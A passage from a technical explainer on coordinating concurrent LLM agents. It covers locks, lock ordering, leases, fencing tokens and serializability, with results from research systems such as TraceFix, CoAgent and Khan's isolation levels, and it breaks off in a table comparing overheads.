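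The clean result also assumes that no agent writes without the lock, which many lock services don't enforce. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which uses advisory locks. These conflict only with other attempts to take the same lock, so a program that ignores them can still change the file. Burrows rejected stricter locks partly because the protected data often belonged to other services, which would have needed extensive changes. At Cursor, some agents updated the shared file without taking the lock. If the model lets an agent do the same, the lost update becomes possible again, unless the tool that writes the record refuses calls from agents that don't hold the lock.

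### Two records and the order of locking

Suppose that there are two records, `x` and `y`, each with its own lock, and that both agents have to change both records. A locks `x` and then `y`, while B locks `y` and then `x`. Each agent releases both locks in one step when it finishes. Ignoring the data, the model has 13 reachable states:

| | B has no locks | B has `y` | B has both | B has finished |
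|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A has no locks** | reachable | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| **A has `x`** | reachable | deadlock | impossible | reachable |
| **A has both** | reachable | impossible | impossible | reachable |
| **A has finished** | reachable | reachable | reachable | reachable |

In the two-step counterexample, A locks `x` and then B locks `y`. A then waits forever for `y`, and B waits forever for `x`. Mutual exclusion still holds because no lock ever has two holders.

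The usual fix is to make both agents acquire locks in the same order. If both must lock `x` before `y`, they can't each hold one lock while waiting for the other, because both need `x` first. The deadlocked state becomes unreachable, and the other 12 states remain.

This extends to any number of agents and locks. Suppose the locks are numbered and every agent takes them only in increasing order. At any moment, the agent holding the highest-numbered lock in use can be waiting only for a lock with a higher number, and every such lock is free. So at least one agent can always continue, unless it has crashed.

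A fixed lock order is harder for an agent to follow than for a conventional program, because a language model often chooses its next call after seeing the result of the last one. An agent that holds `y` may find it also needs `x`, which comes earlier in the order. It then has to release `y`, lock both in order, and read both records again. The lock layer can enforce the order by refusing any request for a lock that comes before one the agent already holds.

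Sometimes an agent doesn't need both locks at once. In one task that Xia and colleagues used to test *TraceFix*, a developer agent locked the code repository and then the build server, while a testing agent locked them in the opposite order. The repair gave each agent only one of the two locks. This is simpler than a fixed locking order, but it works only when the two changes don't have to happen together.

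### Crashes and leases

With a crash step, even the one-record model can get stuck:

```
Crash(a) == /\ pc[a] \notin {"done", "crashed"}
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "crashed"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<x, copy, lock>>
```

The crash step leaves `lock` unchanged, so if A takes the lock and then crashes, B waits forever. TLC's built-in deadlock check finds this only if the model allows no more than one crash. Otherwise B can still crash, and TLC doesn't report a deadlock while any step is possible.

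A model in Surfing Complexity's blog post *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!* (2025) produced the same result without a crash step. The model is written in FizzBee, a specification language with Python-like syntax. FizzBee's checker assumes by default that a process can crash after any statement.

Agents can abandon locks in other ways too. Lin reports that Cursor's agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, failed while holding them, and tried to take locks they already had. With the `Acquire` step above, an agent that tries to take a lock it already has waits for itself. Carlini describes a Claude agent that accidentally killed its own process with a command meant for other programs. Agents in Carlini's compiler project removed their own lock files, so if one stopped this way, its lock file would stay until someone else deleted it.

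The standard remedy is a lease, which expires after a set time, so a crashed holder delays the others only until then. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server, and they favoured short leases. In their analysis of one system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep the copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further.

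Both sides have to agree closely enough on when the lease ends. Gray and Cheriton give the time for which the holder may rely on it as

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − ε)

Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term that the server granted, *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time the message takes to travel, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time each computer takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. The holder therefore stops using the lease slightly early. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slowly, the lease may expire on the server while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors cause only extra traffic.

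Ten seconds is a long lease for a program that exchanges messages in milliseconds, but a generation phase can last minutes. A lease that outlasts every generation phase would make the other agents wait for minutes if its holder crashed. Instead, the software around the agent can keep renewing a short lease while the language model computes. But renewals show only that this software is running. An agent that repeats the same useless call for hours would keep its lease, and limiting renewals could again let leases expire while agents are working.

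### Late writes

To model leases, the engineer adds a step that can free the lock at any moment:

```
Expire == /\ lock # none
          /\ lock' = none
          /\ UNCHANGED <<x, pc, copy>>
```

`Release` now also needs a condition. It should free the lock only if `lock = a`, because otherwise an agent whose lease has expired could release its successor's lease.

The abandoned lock no longer blocks B, but the lost update is back. A shortest counterexample has seven steps:

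```
Start                  x = 0   lease: free
A takes the lease      x = 0   lease: A
A reads 0              x = 0   lease: A
A's lease expires      x = 0   lease: free
B takes the lease      x = 0   lease: B
B reads 0              x = 0   lease: B
B writes 0 + 1         x = 1   lease: B
A writes 0 + 1         x = 1   lease: B
```

The lease service did its job, since it never granted two leases at once. A simply didn't stop when its lease ended.

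*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the same failure in conventional software, where it takes an unusual delay, such as a slow network or a long pause while a program reclaims unused memory. The database HBase once had this bug, and in an incident at GitHub the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. With agents, the failure can happen without an unusual delay, because an ordinary generation phase can outlast a lease.

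Checking the lease just before writing is worth doing, because the lease then has only a moment to expire unnoticed instead of the whole generation phase. But as Kleppmann points out, the program can still pause after the check, or the network can delay the request. The lease model in Surfing Complexity includes such a check, and the model checker still found a run in which two processes were in the protected section at the same time.

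A better lease service doesn't solve the problem either. Jepsen, a project that tests databases, examined etcd, a store that many systems use for coordination. Its report, *etcd 3.4.3* (2020), found no problems with ordinary reads and writes, but concluded that etcd's locks could not guarantee mutual exclusion on a network with unpredictable delays. A bug, since fixed, made the locks even less reliable. In one test, which closely resembled the counter example, programs used the locks to protect updates to a set held outside etcd, and the testers looked for lost updates. etcd's developers replied that a lock is safe only for data held in etcd itself and updated in transactions that check version numbers.

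Some lease services can even give two clients the same lease at once. Redlock, a locking scheme for the Redis data store, requires a client to obtain the lock from a majority of servers, usually three of five. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C. C's clock then jumps forward and its lock expires early, so client 2 gets the lock from C, D and E. Redlock's author, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann kept his original conclusion. The `Expire` step covers such clock errors, so a design that tolerates this step doesn't depend on clocks for safety.

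### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy moves the check to the data store. With each lease, the lease service issues a fencing token, a number higher than all earlier ones. The holder sends the token with each write, and the store rejects a write if it has already accepted one with a higher token. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and pauses. Client 2 then gets token 34 and writes. When client 1 resumes and tries to write with token 33, the store rejects the write.

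Chubby used this idea earlier, letting clients attach a "sequencer" to their requests that contained the lock's name and a number that increased with each new holder. According to Burrows, a server could check the sequencer either with Chubby or against the most recent one it had seen.

In the counter model, `grants` counts the leases so far, `token` holds each agent's number, and `high` is the highest number the store has accepted:

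```
in Acquire(a):   grants' = grants + 1
                 token'  = [token EXCEPT ![a] = grants + 1]
in Write(a):     token[a] >= high
                 high'   = token[a]
```

The model also needs a step that returns the agent to "acquire" after a refused write. Since every new lease raises `grants`, the engineer has to limit the number of leases to keep the model finite.

In the previous counterexample, the store has accepted B's token 2 when A tries to write with token 1, so it refuses. But TLC would find another counterexample, also with seven steps:

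```
Start                            x = 0   high = 0
A takes the lease, token 1       x = 0   high = 0
A reads 0                        x = 0   high = 0
A's lease expires                x = 0   high = 0
B takes the lease, token 2       x = 0   high = 0
B reads 0                        x = 0   high = 0
A writes 0 + 1 with token 1      x = 1   high = 1
B writes 0 + 1 with token 2      x = 1   high = 2
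```

The store accepts A's late write because it hasn't yet received B's token. B then overwrites that write, although B has followed every rule and holds a valid lease.

The blog Surfing Complexity modeled fencing tokens and found a closely related problem, in which two processes could still be in the protected section at once if the one with the lower token reached the data first. The blogger had missed this when reading Kleppmann's article years earlier, and Kleppmann agreed that the tokens don't prevent it. A reader objected that the store still accepts the holders' commands in the right order. That is enough for writes that don't depend on earlier values, but not for the counter, because B's write depends on a value read before A's write.

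One fix is to send the token with reads too. When B reads with token 2, the store sets `high` to 2 and then rejects A's late write. Kleppmann asks for tokens on all accesses, although his example shows only writes.

This version is safe for any number of agents and any timing of the leases. Suppose an agent reads with token *t* and the store later accepts its write with the same token. `high` was *t* after the read and never decreases, and the store accepts the write only if `high` is still at most *t*, so `high` was *t* throughout. Any other access that the store accepted in between must also have carried token *t*. No two leases have the same token, so no other agent can have changed the record. The argument requires the store to check the token and carry out the access in one step.

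It also requires the read and the write to carry the same token. Suppose A reads 0 with token 1, its lease expires, and B increases the counter to 1 with token 2. A's software detects the expired lease, obtains a new one with token 3, and sends the write the language model already prepared. The store accepts it, and B's update is lost. Software that replaces an expired lease must therefore make the agent read the record again.

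The other repair is to check the version on each write, an option Chubby offered for its own small files. The next table compares the possible checks in the two counterexamples.

| What the store checks | A writes after B's write | A writes between B's read and B's write |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | update lost | update lost |
| Tokens on writes | A refused | update lost |
| Tokens on reads and writes | A refused | A refused |
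| Versions on writes | A refused | B refused |

With version checks, the store may reject a write from the agent that holds the lease, but it prevents lost updates to the record even if the lease fails completely. The lease then only helps agents avoid work that the store would reject. Kleppmann similarly distinguishes locks used for efficiency, whose failure wastes some work, from locks used for correctness, whose failure corrupts data.

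All of these checks work only if the store can carry them out. An airline's booking service or an email server won't refuse a request because its fencing token is too old. For such cases, Chubby could keep a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder failed, so that late requests had time to arrive. Burrows calls this weaker safeguard imperfect, and it would fail if a generation phase lasted more than a minute.

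### From a task description to a checked protocol

*TraceFix* automates much of this work for teams of agents. Its input is a plain-language task description that names the agents, shared resources, message channels and tools, but gives no lock order or message sequence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, turns the description into a formal list of agents, locks, counters for pooled resources, and one-way channels with the messages each may carry. A program then checks the list for errors, such as a channel to a nonexistent agent.

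The language model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time and that the agents never deadlock. It also checks that all locks have been released and all messages read when the agents finish. When TLC finds a violation, the language model repairs the steps but doesn't change the list.

All 48 protocols that Xia and colleagues tested eventually passed. Thirty passed on the first attempt, for 14 of the 16 easy tasks, 12 of the 16 medium ones and 4 of the 16 hard ones. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes on average and cost $4.33.

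Locks alone caused no trouble. All nine tasks without messages passed at once, including one with seven agents in a circle, each of which needed two locks that it shared with its neighbours. Xia and colleagues point out that a fixed alphabetical lock order is a well-known pattern that language models reproduce reliably. The failures came from messages combined with retries and branches:

| Reason for a repair | Number |
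|---|---|
| Deadlock | 20 |
| TLC ran out of time | 5 |
| PlusCal syntax error | 3 |
| Unread message at the end | 1 |

In seven of the deadlocks, an agent committed to one kind of message before checking which kind had arrived. In six, a central agent finished while others still needed it. For example, in a task about writing a survey paper, a data analyst answered one request from each researcher and stopped. When the reviewer asked a researcher for revisions, the researcher sent the analyst a new request and waited forever. The reviewer then waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. The repair kept the analyst running until every researcher had reported that it was done.

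The five timeouts slightly weaken the result. The repairs lowered the model's limit on queued messages or simplified its retries, but the real agents could still retry as before. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a model changed this way may no longer cover everything the task needs. When they rechecked five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages per channel, four passed each time. The fifth took more than five minutes at every limit, so its earlier pass presumably relied on a smaller or simpler model.

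### Running the protocols with real agents

Xia and colleagues then had agents carry out the tasks in simulations under four arrangements. In the monitored arrangement, each agent's prompt contained its checked PlusCal steps, and a program refused any use of an undeclared lock, channel or message. The prompt-only arrangement had similar prompts and the same tools, but no monitor. In the mediated arrangement, a central program handled all locks and messages. In the chat-only arrangement, the agents had only a shared chat room.

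With two language models, three levels of simulated tool failures and three repetitions, this came to 3,456 runs. The results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, are below. Livelock means that agents keep acting without making progress.

| | Monitored | Prompt-only | Mediated | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of objectives met | 89.4% | 86.2% | 78.4% | 75.0% |
| Runs that met all objectives | 81.5% | 69.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
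| Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | 8.8% | 21.1% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Calls that met a resource in use | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 61.2% |

With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average scores fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated arrangements and by 30 to 36 in the other two. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the checked protocol. But the prompt-only agents also had prompts derived from that protocol, so the difference between the prompt-only and monitored agents reflects the value of enforcement more than that of model checking.

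A separate paired test isolated the effect of model checking by comparing versions of 15 protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had failed, all under the monitored arrangement. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed versions and 14.1% with the passing ones (about 42 and 19 of 135 runs), and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The benefit was largest when the simulation included tool failures, as expected for faults that depend on retries. It was clear for protocols that had failed because of a deadlock, but mixed for those that had failed because TLC ran out of time.

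One pair of versions shows how easily ordinary trials miss such faults. In the failed version, the developer and the test runner took locks in opposite orders, yet none of its nine runs deadlocked. Without tool failures, both versions met every objective. With two tool failures per run, the repaired version still met them all, but the failed version met only 70.8%.

Deadlocks remained because the monitor enforced less than TLC had checked. It ensured that agents used only declared locks and channels, and that no two agents held the same lock. Only the prompt specified the order of the steps. If an agent locked the build server before the repository instead of after it, the monitor allowed both calls because both locks were declared. The agents could then reach a deadlock that was impossible in the checked model. Xia and colleagues propose that the monitor also track each agent's position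 in its steps, which the model represents with the variable `pc`.

Xia and colleagues attribute all of the remaining 8.8% to this gap, which seems too simple. The figure includes livelock, which TLC didn't check for, so agents could follow a checked protocol exactly and still make no progress. Deadlock freedom also means only that some agent can take a step, and a language model may fail to take it. Even with the mediator, which made protocol violations impossible, 4.5% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock.

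The mediated agents finished fewer tasks because they couldn't adapt when a tool failed in a way the protocol didn't cover. The mediator had no alternative steps to offer, and the run often stalled with only a few objectives left. The monitored agents could try another tool or repeat the work, as long as they used the declared locks and channels. Xia and colleagues see this as a basic tension between safety and flexibility. The result may also reflect incomplete protocols, because a mediator could handle any tool failure for which the protocol included recovery steps. Xia and colleagues did not test a mediator with more complete protocols.

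### Needing fewer locks

For many tasks, avoiding sharing is easier than checking a lock protocol. In these simulations, one agent working alone took about 304 seconds per task, compared with 93 seconds for the monitored team, but cost 10 cents instead of 19. Coding agents can each work on their own copy of the files and merge the results later. Copying isn't possible for resources such as laboratory instruments, which several agents may need.

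Carlini's agents worked on separate copies of the code and had frequent merge conflicts, which they could usually resolve. Separate copies didn't help when all 16 agents were fixing the same bug in the Linux kernel build. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler, GCC, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so that different agents found bugs in different files.

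Cursor replaced its locks with version checks, which Lin found simpler and more robust. But the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the work between planners, which created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with the others. This let hundreds of workers add code to the same project with few conflicts.

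## Checking that agents do not act on outdated data

A version check on the record an agent writes prevents lost updates to that record, but it does not prevent the trip-date failure. The flight agent reads the date from the trip record and writes the ticket to a different record, which nobody else has changed. The check passes even though the trip date has changed since the agent read it, and the agent books the wrong day. To prevent this, the lock layer has to cover the records an agent has read as well as those it writes. Databases have the same problem, and researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s.

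### Serializability and the precedence graph

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as all the steps of one booking. If every transaction is correct when it runs alone, running them one after another is safe. Serializability guarantees that a concurrent run has the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order, no matter which. *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) gives the example of transactions that each request a seat on a flight. Different orders may assign the seats differently, but none sells a seat twice.

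To test a run, engineers draw a precedence graph with one node for each transaction. Two operations conflict if they come from different transactions, use the same data item, and include at least one write. For each conflict, an arrow leads from the transaction that acted first to the one that acted second. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) calls a run serializable if it has the same graph as some run that executes the transactions one at a time, which means the arrows must not form a cycle. The test is conservative, because it rejects some runs that have the same result as a one-at-a-time run.

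In the counter example, A reads 0 before B writes, so an arrow leads from A to B. B also reads 0 before A writes, so another arrow leads from B to A. The two arrows form a cycle, so the run with the lost update is not serializable.

The trip-date failure passes the test. The flight agent reads the date before the traveller's agent changes it, so the graph has one arrow and no cycle. The result is the same as if the flight agent had booked first and the traveller had changed the date afterwards, so serializability alone does not rule out the wrong ticket.

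Suppose the traveller's agent first checks whether a ticket exists, finds none, and then changes the date. It reads the ticket record before the flight agent writes it, which adds an arrow in the other direction and completes a cycle. Running the agents one after the other could not produce this result. If the traveller's agent had run second, it would have found a ticket, and if it had run first, the ticket would be for 21 June.

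### Locking, validation and snapshots

Two-phase locking guarantees serializability with two rules. A transaction must lock every item before using it, and it must not acquire any lock after releasing one. Locking every item is not enough without the second rule. Suppose `x` and `y` both hold 100 and must stay equal. One transaction adds 100 to each, and another doubles each. The first transaction locks `x`, adds 100 and releases it. The second then locks both, doubles both and releases them. When the first then locks `y` and adds 100, `x` is 400 and `y` is 300.

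Eswaran and colleagues proved that the two rules are enough. If an arrow leads from one transaction to another, the first must have released some item before the second locked it. The second was still acquiring locks then, so it had not yet released any. Every arrow therefore leads from a transaction that began releasing locks earlier to one that began later, so the arrows cannot form a cycle. Eswaran and colleagues also showed that any transaction that breaks either rule can produce a non-serializable run with some other transaction.

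Optimistic validation lets transactions run without locks. Each transaction keeps its changes in a private buffer, and the system records which items the transaction reads. When the transaction is ready to commit (make its changes final), the system checks whether another transaction has changed any of those items since they were read. If not, the system applies the changes. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the transaction.

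Either method would prevent the wrong ticket, even in the serializable version of the story. With locking, the traveller's agent waits until the booking is complete, and with validation, the system rejects the booking because the date has changed.

Snapshot isolation is weaker. Each transaction reads from a copy of the data fixed when it starts, and it fails only if another transaction has since written to an item that it also writes. This prevents the lost update in the counter, but it doesn't prevent write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) describes write skew as a case where one transaction reads *x* and writes *y* while another reads *y* and writes *x*. This happens in the version of the trip where the traveller's agent checks for a ticket first, with the date as *x* and the ticket as *y*. Both agents succeed because they write to different records.

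Some widely used databases have this weakness by design. Amazon's Aurora DSQL offers only snapshot isolation, because reads far outnumber writes and transactions fail less often if only writes can conflict. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), customers avoid write skew by designing their tables so that any two transactions that would together break a business rule must write to the same item, or by using a command that makes a read conflict like a write. The flight agent could use the first method by marking the trip record as "booked" when it issues the ticket.

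Guarantees of different strength are called isolation levels. The SQL standard defined them by listing patterns that each level forbids, but Berenson and colleagues showed that forbidding all three patterns still did not ensure serializability. *Weak Consistency* (Adya, 1999) developed a more general theory, which defines the levels by the cycles they forbid in the graph. *A New Basis for an SQL Isolation Level Standard* takes this approach. Its lowest level forbids only cycles made up of writes, and serializability forbids all cycles. These definitions apply to any mechanism, whether it uses locks or validation.

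### Long generation, broad reads and effects without an undo

Database designers assumed that transactions are short, but an agent that follows two-phase locking may hold its locks for minutes while the language model computes. An agent that fails validation has wasted minutes of computation.

Agents also search whole code repositories or list every service in a cluster before changing one line, and each item they read is another possible conflict. The software that tracks these reads may miss some of them. *CoAgent* cites a measurement from S-Bus in which the tracking layer could not detect 74% of the reads in a set of coding tasks.

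Agents can still act on outdated data when each has a separate copy of the files. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by its old name. The agents edit different files, so a line-by-line merge finds no conflict, but the merged program fails.

Validation relies on a private buffer, and locking relies on rolling back one of two deadlocked transactions, but neither can take back an outside effect such as a sent email. Traditional systems handle such effects with compensation, in which each step has a second action that makes up for it, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the system runs these compensating actions in reverse order, a pattern known as a saga. SagaLLM applies this pattern to agents and, according to *POLAR* (2026), uses a language model to write the compensating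 actions when it constructs the workflow.

Compensation rarely restores the earlier state fully, since cancelling a flight may incur a fee and the recipient of an email may already have read it. It is also uncommon, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The Model Context Protocol lets providers mark a tool as destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that this mark does not name an action that would reverse the tool's effects.

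Other systems delay the effects of an agent's actions. Atomix treats tool calls as transactions and releases their effects only when it is safe. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) extends the delay to a whole task, so that the software can check all the planned effects together before releasing any. Delaying effects works for an email but not for a step whose result the agent needs to continue. CodeCRDT instead avoids conflicts by using data structures that merge concurrent edits automatically. Its agents end up with the same code, but that code may still be based on outdated information.

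### Four anomalies in a shared memory

Khan defines four failures precisely enough for TLC to find. In Khan's model, an operation reads some memory cells and the list of tools, generates its output, and then writes all its changes at once. Let *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the times at which operation *i* reads and writes. Stale generation, the failure in the trip-date example, occurs if two operations *i* and *j* by different agents and a cell *c* exist such that *i* reads *c*, *j* writes *c*, and

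*r*<sub>*i*</sub> < *w*<sub>*j*</sub> < *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and *read*<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*) ≠ *written*<sub>*j*</sub>(*c*)

Here *read*<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*) is the value *i* read and *written*<sub>*j*</sub>(*c*) is the value *j* wrote. The table gives the conditions for all four failures in words, with an example of each.

| Anomaly | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a cell between an operation's read and its write | Agent 2 reads an empty cell at time 0, agent 1 writes to it at time 1, and agent 2 commits at time 2 (five states) |
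| Phantom tool | The planned tool is on the list when the operation reads it, but not when it writes | An agent plans to use tool 1, someone removes tool 1, and the agent commits (four states) |
| Causal cascade | An operation stands although it depends on one that the system has aborted | One operation writes a value, another reads it and commits, and the system then aborts the first (two operations) |
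| Tool-effect reordering | An operation issues at least two effects, and they take place in a different order | An agent writes to cell 1 and then cell 2, but the changes arrive in reverse (three states) |

The causal cascade is a side effect of compensation. If the system cancels a flight after another agent has booked a hotel for the same dates, the hotel booking no longer has a basis. Ordinary logs do not record which operations depend on which, so Khan's detector for such logs flags any read of a value that no logged operation wrote. This broader condition catches every cascade but also gives false alarms for data that was there from the start.

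Khan also used TLC to check whether stale generation can happen when every read returns the latest value at the time of reading. It still can, and TLC produced the same five-state trace, because the data can change during the generation phase, after the agent has read it.

### Five levels and what Khan proved about them

Khan defines levels that each prevent one more of the anomalies than the level below. The order in which the anomalies are added is a practical choice, and 23 other orders would be equally valid. The proofs use Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about programs written in Rust.

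| Level | Also prevents | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | none | – |
| L1 | stale generation | locks, or validation of reads | proofs for three runtimes that Khan ran with live agents |
| L2 | causal cascade | aborting everything that depends on an aborted operation | proofs for a model and an executable version; replays of live sessions |
| L3 | tool-effect reordering | releasing effects in the order issued | proofs for a model and an executable version; artificial tests |
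| L4 | phantom tool | checking that the tool is unchanged, or fixing its definition at the start | proofs for a model and an executable version; artificial tests |

The L1 runtimes are reference programs for experiments, not commercial products, although Khan calls them "deployed". One uses locks, another validates all reads, and both prevent stale generation without further conditions. The third uses ordinary snapshot isolation, and its proof assumes that every operation writes something, because the runtime does not validate operations that only read. This gap appeared in 3 of 100 sessions of a ticket-handling workload. An agent read the first version of a ticket and passed its conclusion on in a message, while another agent revised the ticket.

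For L2, Khan recorded 600 sessions in which a supervising agent could withdraw another agent's plan, and replayed them with and without protection. The supervisor withdrew the plan in 120 sessions. Work based on the withdrawn plan survived in all 120 without protection and in none with it. For L3 and L4, the unprotected versions failed in all 1,000 artificial tests and the protected ones in none. These tests confirm that the code behaves as proved, but they don't measure how often the anomalies occur in real use.

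The development contains 274 proved statements, with no steps left out. The proofs assume that Verus, its constraint solver and its standard library are correct. They also rely on two assumptions about how the model represents names and empty values, and on three unproved statements about the lock that stops the program's own threads from interfering with each other. Khan proved that the L1 code behaves as the models describe (a method called refinement), but this proof too assumes that the lock works correctly.

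Khan assumes that what an agent reads fully determines what it writes, but the proofs don't use this assumption, so the protections work whatever the agents write. The assumption matters only for inferring that an agent with up-to-date data would have acted differently. Khan tested this by repeating prompts with the newer value and checking whether the agent's decision changed. It changed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a shared document, in 18 of 33 for one that resolved tickets, and in none of 100 for an editor that wrote its text independently of what it had read. A detected anomaly is therefore sometimes harmless, depending on how the agent uses the data.

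### Lost and reordered changes in existing software

ByteDance's deer-flow, an open-source agent application, had a bug in which the user's to-do list appeared while the agents worked and vanished when they finished. A later step in the workflow returned an update with an empty to-do field, and the framework, LangGraph, replaced the stored list with it. Khan reproduced the loss without a language model, using the project's test. The fix was a function that merges updates instead of replacing the old value. Khan proved that no contribution is lost in a model of this kind of merging. The fix then conflicted with another component that had declared the same field with a different type, and removing the fix brought the bug back.

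Khan treats this as a lost update at L0 but does not claim that it is a stale generation. The loss does not require unlucky timing, because the step that erases the list runs after the others. A test with Letta, a system that gives agents a shared memory, is closer to the counter example. Four agents added text to one shared block at the same time over six rounds, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

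LangGraph can also reorder the effects of tool calls, because it starts them all together when a language model requests several at once. In Khan's test, an agent issued five steps in the right order, from creating a database to enabling live traffic. The tools had simulated delays, and the fastest step finished first, so traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The list of results still showed the original order, so a developer reading the transcript would see nothing wrong. Running the calls one at a time removed all the reorderings.

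It is unclear how often agents act on outdated data in practice. Yang and colleagues attribute many failures of agent teams to concurrency. They cite MAST, a study that attributed 36.9% of such failures to misalignment between agents, and name stale reads and inconsistent state as the cause. Khan's results cast doubt on this. Khan ran the stale-generation detector on the 600 MAST runs that the software could parse, about half the published collection, and found no stale generation. In few of these runs did agents read and write the same data. Yang and colleagues also count messages between agents as shared state, and Khan's detector mostly does not cover these messages. Even so, the 36.9% is at best an upper limit on the share of failures caused by concurrency. In Khan's six scenarios based on public example programs, however, stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions with a shared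 workspace and in none of the 500 without one.

### The canary release

*CoAgent* reports a failure with two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, which runs many services on shared machines. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its software. A faulty update has left three services, including `geo`, on a bad image. Agent A must find and repair all affected services. Agent B must prepare a canary release, a copy of `geo` that will later receive a small share of the traffic. The copy must use the same image as `geo`.

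| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A lists the services | A plans to repair three |
| 4.5 s | B reads `geo`'s image | B gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | `geo` is correct, but the canary is not |

Both agents report success. A's final check lists the canary, but A considers it outside the task. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had run first, A would have found four services to repair. Either order would have given the canary the right image, so the actual result matches neither.

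B reads `geo` before A changes it, and A reads the list of services before B adds to it. These two dependencies form a cycle, as in write skew. Making sure that no two agents write to the same object is a common precaution, but it does not prevent this conflict, because A changes only existing services and B only creates a new one. Snapshot isolation would also let both agents commit.

Validation would catch the failure only if A's listing and repairs belonged to the same transaction. If each tool call were a separate transaction, A's repairs would pass because nobody else had changed those three services. Short transactions have less overhead, but they don't protect a plan that spans several of them.

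### Notifying agents instead of blocking them

*CoAgent* lets both agents continue and tells them about relevant changes. Before they start, the software sets the order that the result must match, for example A before B. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. When A changes something that B has already read, the software sends B a notification with the new value. B's language model decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the parts that depend on the change. In the canary case, B changed the canary's image with a single command and kept the rest of its work.

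Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. If they went both ways, two agents could disrupt each other forever. For instance, if one must set *x* to half of *y* and the other must set *y* to half of *x*, each correction would trigger another.

Writes take effect immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. Before acting, each tool therefore saves what it needs to reverse its action. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first makes a copy. If an earlier agent writes late, the software reverses the later agent's write when necessary and applies both writes in the right order. Some actions, such as payments and emails, cannot be reversed, so an agent can perform them only after all earlier agents have finished.

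The paper outlines a proof that the final result is serializable, but the proof assumes that the language model judges every notification correctly, that each agent would succeed alone, and that the tools' declarations are complete. In tests with the language model DeepSeek v4 flash, an agent received a notification and misjudged its relevance in 5 of 100 trials. The guarantee failed in those trials, though that error rate may be acceptable for many tasks. With locks, a language model's poor judgment can lead to a bad decision, but it cannot make the run non-serializable. The guarantee also covers only the final state, so anyone who uses the canary before B repairs it is affected by the bad image.

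The 100 trials covered ten pairs of tasks from office work and cluster repair, with the second task in each pair written to conflict with the first. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that matched the result of running the two tasks in one order or the other. With notifications, the share was about 5% below that of agents running one after the other.

### Checking a condition instead of a version

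Unlike version checks, notifications let agents ignore harmless changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar advantage without relying on a language model's judgment. In one example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The promotion is still safe if someone adds an audit note, which changes the record's version, but not if the snapshot fails a new validation. A version check rejects the promotion in both cases. The alternative is to write down the condition for a safe promotion and have the database check it in the same step as the write.

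Zheng and colleagues compared these checks on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation in a PostgreSQL database. In 1,600 scripted cases with harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the operations and the written conditions blocked none. Neither check allowed an unsafe write in the cases that the conditions were meant to cover, but the written conditions failed to stop any of the five additional hazards that they did not mention. Written conditions protect only against the hazards they cover, whereas a version check does not require anyone to specify which changes matter.

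Some tools require the language model to repeat the version number it was shown. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so an unsafe write went through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three models, and never when the software stored the version number itself.

### The cost of locking and retrying

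Khan and *CoAgent* seem to disagree about how much overhead the classical methods add. Khan concludes that the overhead is modest. Locking had no measurable effect on token use in two of three workloads, but in the third it increased token use by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation made no measurable difference in any of the three, although a separate comparison with randomly injected aborts showed an increase of about 8% in one. When Khan increased the number of conflicts, token use rose in proportion to the share of operations that failed, by roughly one extra generation per failure.

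*CoAgent* concludes that the classical methods cancel most of the benefit of running agents concurrently. The table gives the average speed over all ten pairs and the time for the canary case.

| Method | Average speed compared with one at a time | Time for the canary case | Correct canary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.00 | 50.2 s | yes |
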